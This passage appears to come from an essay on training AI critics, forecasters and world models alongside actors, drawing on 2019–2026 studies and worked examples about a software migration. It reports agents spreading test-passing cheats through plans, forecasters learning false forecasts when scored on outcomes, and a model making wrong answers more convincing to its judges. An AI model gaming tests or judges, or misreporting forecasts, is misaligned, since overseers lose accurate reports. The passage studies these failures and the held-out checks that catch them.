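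The results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model. In its experiments, cheating spread through shared code, shared memory and written plans. Agents that had learned to cheat as programmers put cheats into plans for other agents, and those agents sometimes carried out the cheats. Anyone who separates planning from acting therefore has to check the plans as well as the finished work.

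Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats that Hu and colleagues studied, but they also rejected some genuine solutions. Access to a result helps a critic only if the actor cannot fake it. The cheats were designed to pass the ordinary tests, and most verifiers let more of them through when shown that the code had passed those tests.

### Reading outcomes and being scored on them

A trained critic also needs data on new outcomes as the actor changes. In an experiment from *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), an actor trained against a frozen critic. The critic's average estimate rose from about 3 in log-odds, which is already a 95% chance of success, to over 80, while the actor's real success rate fell from 78% to 0%. A better frozen critic did not prevent this, but refitting the critic after every actor update kept its estimates realistic.

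Refitting, like training on past records, gives the critic no credit for causing an outcome. But a critic rewarded for what happens after the actor reads its message can gain by changing that outcome.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic to write advice for an actor whose weights stay fixed, and rewards the critic if the actor then succeeds. This raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write the whole solution for the actor to copy. The critic is then a second actor, and if the end-state score has a flaw, training rewards advice that exploits it.

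Rewarding helpful advice doesn't necessarily produce good judgment either. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic rewarded according to the actor's answers became too conservative and encouraged the actor to leave its answers unchanged. The paper suggests this happened because such rewards neglect the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding the critic for accurate forecasts instead can bring back the incentive not to report faults.

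A critic can check how the software migration turned out without being scored on the result. It can count the records in both databases afterward and report that 2,000 are missing, and its weights stay the same. Developers can also train it to forecast the recorded results of old migrations that it had no part in. It gains a stake in the outcome only if they reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to how migrations turn out after the actor has read its comments. Consequence invariance, the rule that Bengio and colleagues set for the Scientist AI Predictor, forbids both practices.

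The rule is hardest to follow when a critic must be refitted often, because its comments have influenced the work that produced the newest outcomes. Developers could borrow the counterfactual oracle's method, training and selecting the critic only on a few randomly chosen runs in which the actor never sees its comments, but training data would then accumulate as slowly as it does for the oracle.

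## Joint training on the end state

The most convenient way to keep a forecaster up to date with a changing actor is to train the two together. *Joint training* updates both on a shared score, usually one based on the end state, such as whether the task succeeded. The forecaster is then rewarded for what its forecasts lead the actor to do, which violates consequence invariance. If a false forecast makes the actor more successful, the forecaster is rewarded for making it.

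### A false forecast that improves the result

Suppose an actor checks its work on the software migration only if the forecast of success is below 0.5. The migration succeeds with probability 0.6 without the check and 0.8 with it. A forecaster scored on accuracy alone says 0.6. The actor then skips the check, the forecast is correct, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the forecaster says 0.49 instead, the actor checks its work and the probability of success rises to 0.8. The forecast is then 0.31 too low, and its expected loss is

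(0.49 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0961 + 0.16 = 0.2561,

which is slightly worse.

If the forecaster also earns λ points when the migration succeeds, the honest forecast scores 0.6λ − 0.24 on average and the false one scores 0.8λ − 0.2561. The false forecast therefore scores higher when 0.2λ exceeds 0.0161, which happens at any end-state weight λ above about 0.08. If the forecaster can report 0.499, the threshold falls to about 0.053.

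This falsehood helps because the actor follows a bad rule. Checking raises the chance of success whatever the forecast is, so the actor should always check, and the forecaster compensates by giving an overly pessimistic forecast. But the forecaster is then making a decision that the developers gave to the actor, based only on the end-state score. Suppose each check also takes the company's website offline for a day, and the score doesn't count that. The forecaster will still report 0.49, even if the company would rather skip the check and accept the extra risk.

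The forecast also misleads its other readers. A manager who sees 49% might cancel a migration that had an 80% chance of success. If she knows about this habit, she can read 49% as 80%, but only if the forecaster always uses 49% that way. Suppose a harder kind of migration succeeds 30% of the time without a check and 49% with one. The honest forecast for it is also 49%. The number then works as an instruction to check, and no recalibration can show whether the chance of success is 49% or 80%.

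Developers can get the 80% success rate without a false forecast. If they make the actor check every time, 0.8 is both the honest forecast and the best-scoring one. They can also ask for one forecast without the check, which would be 0.6, and one with it, which would be 0.8, and let the actor choose whether to check.

### Why one score makes one agent

In joint training, the forecaster and the actor both learn from the shared score, λ × success minus the Brier loss. Training favours any change to either model that raises this score, so the pair has the same incentives as the single agent that separation was meant to replace. For example, the pair scores 0 if the forecaster predicts 0 and the actor ruins the migration. Always checking and forecasting 0.8 scores an average of 0.8λ − 0.16, which is lower than 0 when λ is below 0.2.

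A weight below 0.2 favours sabotage by the pair, and a weight above 0.08 favours a false forecast as long as the actor keeps its old rule, so no weight avoids both problems.

Above 0.2, the best combination is honest, with the actor always checking and the forecaster giving 0.8. But training may never reach it. If the forecaster already gives 0.49, it would do worse by switching to 0.8 while the actor's policy stayed the same, because the actor would stop checking. The actor gains nothing by learning to check at higher forecasts, because it never receives any. The pair can stay like this indefinitely, with a good success rate and a false forecast.

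### Models that only have to support good decisions

Reinforcement learning researchers call the conflict between accurate predictions and useful ones *objective mismatch*. It arises because developers usually train an agent's world model to predict recorded results and then use it to choose actions or train the actor, but a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a model that is accurate only where the task requires it can support strong control.

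DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is built on this idea (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). For each of several imagined moves, its training loss adds up the errors in only three predictions: the immediate reward, the *value* (the total reward still to come) and the move that a search would choose. The model doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like, and its internal state doesn't have to match the real state of the game. MuZero played Go slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, although only AlphaZero had been given the rules.

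*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the theory behind such models. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updated values when the agent looks one step ahead. A model of the migration could thus fail to distinguish two error messages if both left the same chance of success. It would still support good decisions, but an engineer who used it to predict which message would appear could get a wrong answer.

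MuZero's training does not directly reward false predictions. In board games, the value target is the final result, so predicting a win in a lost game increases the training loss. Even so, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses that train a model to predict values, such as MuZero's, do not always recover the correct model or the correct values as normally used.

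A loss on values can favour a wrong model. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of one sampled prediction and the value of the real outcome. A model that correctly samples each state half the time has an expected loss of 0.5, while a model that always predicts a state worth 0.5, which never occurs, has an expected loss of 0.25.

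### Models that are optimistic on purpose

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, go further and train the world model and the policy (the actor's rule for choosing actions) on the same objective. Both try to produce imagined sequences of events that look realistic and earn high reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best model for this purpose is generally not the true one. If p(τ) is the real probability of a sequence of events τ, and R(τ) is its total reward, the best model gives it the probability

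q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′),

where the sum covers every possible sequence τ′. The model exaggerates the chance of each outcome in proportion to its reward. Suppose a migration that succeeds 60% of the time is worth 1 point if it succeeds and 0.1 if it fails. The best model then puts the probability of success at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 94%. As the reward for failure approaches zero, the predicted chance of success approaches 100%.

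In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid while random noise pushes it equally in all directions. But the jointly trained model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. This agent learned the task faster than one that used ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfect model. In a simulated robot task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the gripper before the gripper touched it.

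The shared objective penalizes imagined events that are unlikely in reality. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this penalty keeps the objective from exceeding the logarithm of the policy's true expected reward. The objective can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of how well the model and policy perform together, even though the model's own predictions are too optimistic. However, the penalty discouraged exploration in the robot tasks, so they removed it from the policy's reward there, and the proof no longer applied.

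Some optimism can be useful because a model that learns only from the agent's own actions can forecast their results accurately but remain wrong about actions the agent never takes. Suppose a company believes that the one-night migration works half the time and the week-long plan works 40% of the time. It always picks the one-night plan, finds that it does work half the time, and never discovers that the week-long plan works 90% of the time. Raising the forecast for the week-long plan above 50% would lead the company to try it, and the results would then correct the forecast.

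*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to DreamerV3, a system that trains its world model on real data and its actor on imagined data. It added a term to the world model's loss that favours predictions of high reward. On 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of a human's, but nearly all of that gain came from two games, Krull and Up N Down. The method also helped on several tasks with rare rewards. The weight on the optimistic term was only 0.0001, and raising it to 0.1 drastically reduced performance in one of the control tasks.

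A later method adjusts a robot's world model while the robot is working. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, minimize

prediction loss + α × planning cost,

where the planning cost is how far the imagined plans end up from the goal. The candidate plans stay fixed while the model's weights change, so the model lowers this cost by predicting that the same plans will get closer to the goal. The weight α does the same job as λ in the checking example.

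When the images or physics differed from those in training, this method raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a frozen model, compared with 6.9 points for adjusting the model for prediction alone. On one block-pushing test, the optimistic method succeeded 76% of the time, the prediction-only method 45%, and a pessimistic version, which reversed the sign of the planning term, 33%.

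The optimistic models predicted more progress from their plans, but they were not consistently more accurate about the actions the robot took. On a reaching task, however, the optimistic model was more accurate about a successful route the robot had never tried. Optimism can therefore make a model more accurate, provided real results keep correcting it. The method also restores the original weights after each task, which stops the bias from building up.

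### Language agents trained with their world models

Training language-model agents together with world models has become common. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists examples from web browsing, Minecraft and driving. In several of them, training never rewards the predictions for the agent's success.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights for both acting and forecasting. Task reward trains the words that make up an action, while a separate loss trains the model to predict the environment's real reply. The prediction loss is multiplied by 1 minus the agent's average score as a fraction of the maximum, so prediction counts for less as the agent improves. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 70.0% to 77.9% on text-based household tasks and from 60.6% to 68.6% on a simulated shopping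 site. False predictions earn no reward, but habits learned in one job can still carry over to the other through the shared weights.

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate world model on the real results of the agent's actions. The agent drafts an action, reads the world model's prediction of the result, and decides whether to revise the draft. With four-billion-parameter models, the average success rate across six tests was 60.2%, compared with 51.5% for the best earlier method.

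A third system comes closest to the separation this approach calls for. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches separate sets of trainable weights to one base model for the actor, the world model and a critic. The actor proposes several actions, the world model predicts the reply to each, and the critic estimates the chance of success after each predicted reply. Comparing these estimates helps train the actor. The world model learns only from real replies, and the critic learns mainly from real results.

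The critic's comparisons are often wrong. In a preliminary test, it ranked 57% of pairs of actions correctly, rising to 71% for the quarter of pairs where its estimates differed most. Gao and colleagues therefore restart some episodes partway through with a different action and use the actual results to decide how much weight to give a difference of a given size. Success on the household tasks rose from 63.5% with ordinary training to 87.5%, and on a set of science tasks from 39.3% to 52.9%. An actor can thus improve a great deal with the help of a forecaster that is not rewarded for the actor's success.

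Even when a forecaster's loss contains no reward, the choice of training data can still bias it toward success. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes WebEvolver, which repeatedly retrains an agent and its world model on successful attempts only. If the migration succeeds 60% of the time and developers delete the records of every failure, a model trained on the remaining records will predict success every time. The formula from Eysenbach and colleagues gives the same distribution when the reward for failure is close to zero.

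Robot world models show a similar bias without joint training. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model's video shows a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed.

Other methods use the agent's decisions to shape what the world model learns. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later replies to select which parts of an observation the model should learn to predict, but the real environment still determines the correct prediction. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) instead rewards the model when its predicted state leads the agent to the same action as the real state would. A model trained this way can be wrong about anything the agent ignores, so its predictions are less useful to readers other than that agent.

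### A judge that approves more and more wrong answers

A judge's verdicts can also become less reliable when they are used to train the actor. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) in which a model approved more and more of its own answers while their accuracy stayed the same.

In Zhou's experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each school mathematics question four times and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using a short reply format that suppressed the model's reasoning. After two rounds of training, the share of answers the model accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy had stayed at about 0.20.

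An unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 65% before, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. This check was needed because one model played both roles, and training could have made its judging more lenient. Judges that had played no part in the training were also fooled. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not rise faster than accuracy.

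| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Training against judges from all three families at once raised the share of wrong answers they jointly accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

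The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was instructed to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou then retrained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match.

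The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so models that are usually right can mislead less often. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 0.09. With a Gemma model in both roles, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a similar pattern with separate judges. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate for answers to unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, but accuracy did not detectably improve when the model always chose its most likely next word. Accuracy during training did rise, because the model's random samples came to resemble its most likely answers. A developer who watched only training accuracy might think the model had learned to solve more problems.

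### Selection without gradients

Developers can produce the same effects as joint training without giving the models a shared loss. One way is *population-based training*, which repeatedly copies the best performers among many models. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the honest forecast for both is 0. Forecasting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the current expected loss, but makes the first number exactly 0 at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient training learned the honest forecast. With population-based training, models often learned to forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Models that made the later numbers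 predictable had lower losses, so selection copied them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike also simulated a news recommender, where selecting models by accuracy made users' interests drift more. They tried moving the models between copies of the environment, so that each model's influence benefited whichever model came next. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

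Choosing the best of several finished systems is a weaker form of the same process. Suppose a company trains 20 forecasters separately, purely for accuracy, and pairs each with the actor that checks its work only when the forecast is below 0.5. The correct forecast is 0.6, but each forecaster has a fixed error, and these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 across forecasters. Each forecaster has about a 16% chance of forecasting below 0.5, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 does. The pairs with these pessimistic forecasters succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%. If the company measures success carefully and keeps the best pair, it will almost certainly keep an inaccurate forecaster, even though no training run rewarded inaccuracy.

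Researchers often do not audit this kind of selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to choose between versions, and 22% audited two or more complete repetitions of the process.

### Freezing, separate losses and held-out outcomes

A frozen forecaster can't drift, so in the checking example it would keep forecasting 0.6 however often the actor trained. But an actor that keeps learning can exploit the forecaster's fixed errors, as Zhou's model did with the unchanged judge, and the forecasts go out of date as the actor changes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared models and policies from different stages of training and found that each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. Freezing can also slow learning. In *Co-Evolving Latent Action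 World Models* (2025), a component that learns to represent actions in video improved steadily with a frozen world model, but much faster when the two trained together.

Separate losses let the forecaster keep learning without rewarding it for the actor's success. Suppose the forecaster in the checking example starts at 0.4 and learns only to match recorded outcomes. The actor checks its work, 80% of migrations succeed, and the forecast rises. Once it passes 0.5, the checks stop, only 60% succeed, and the forecast settles at an accurate 0.6. This pair's success rate would be 20 percentage points lower than a jointly trained pair's until somebody corrected the actor's rule. Developers who respond by choosing the pair with the higher success rate, or by deleting failures from the forecaster's data, undo the separation even if they leave both losses unchanged.

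*Held-out outcomes*, which developers use neither for training nor for choosing between versions, can reveal a false forecaster. If the forecaster gives each of 50 migrations a 49% chance of success, about 25 should succeed. With the actor's checks, about 40 would, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add that whoever grades the outcomes must not share the judge's errors, since a related judge could approve the same wrong answers on new tasks.

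Even a well-kept set of held-out outcomes may not reveal that a forecast came true because people believed it. If the newspaper AI announced that a bank run was certain, it would be right 94.6% of the time, so its record would look excellent. To detect the forecast's influence, developers would also need cases in which nobody read it.
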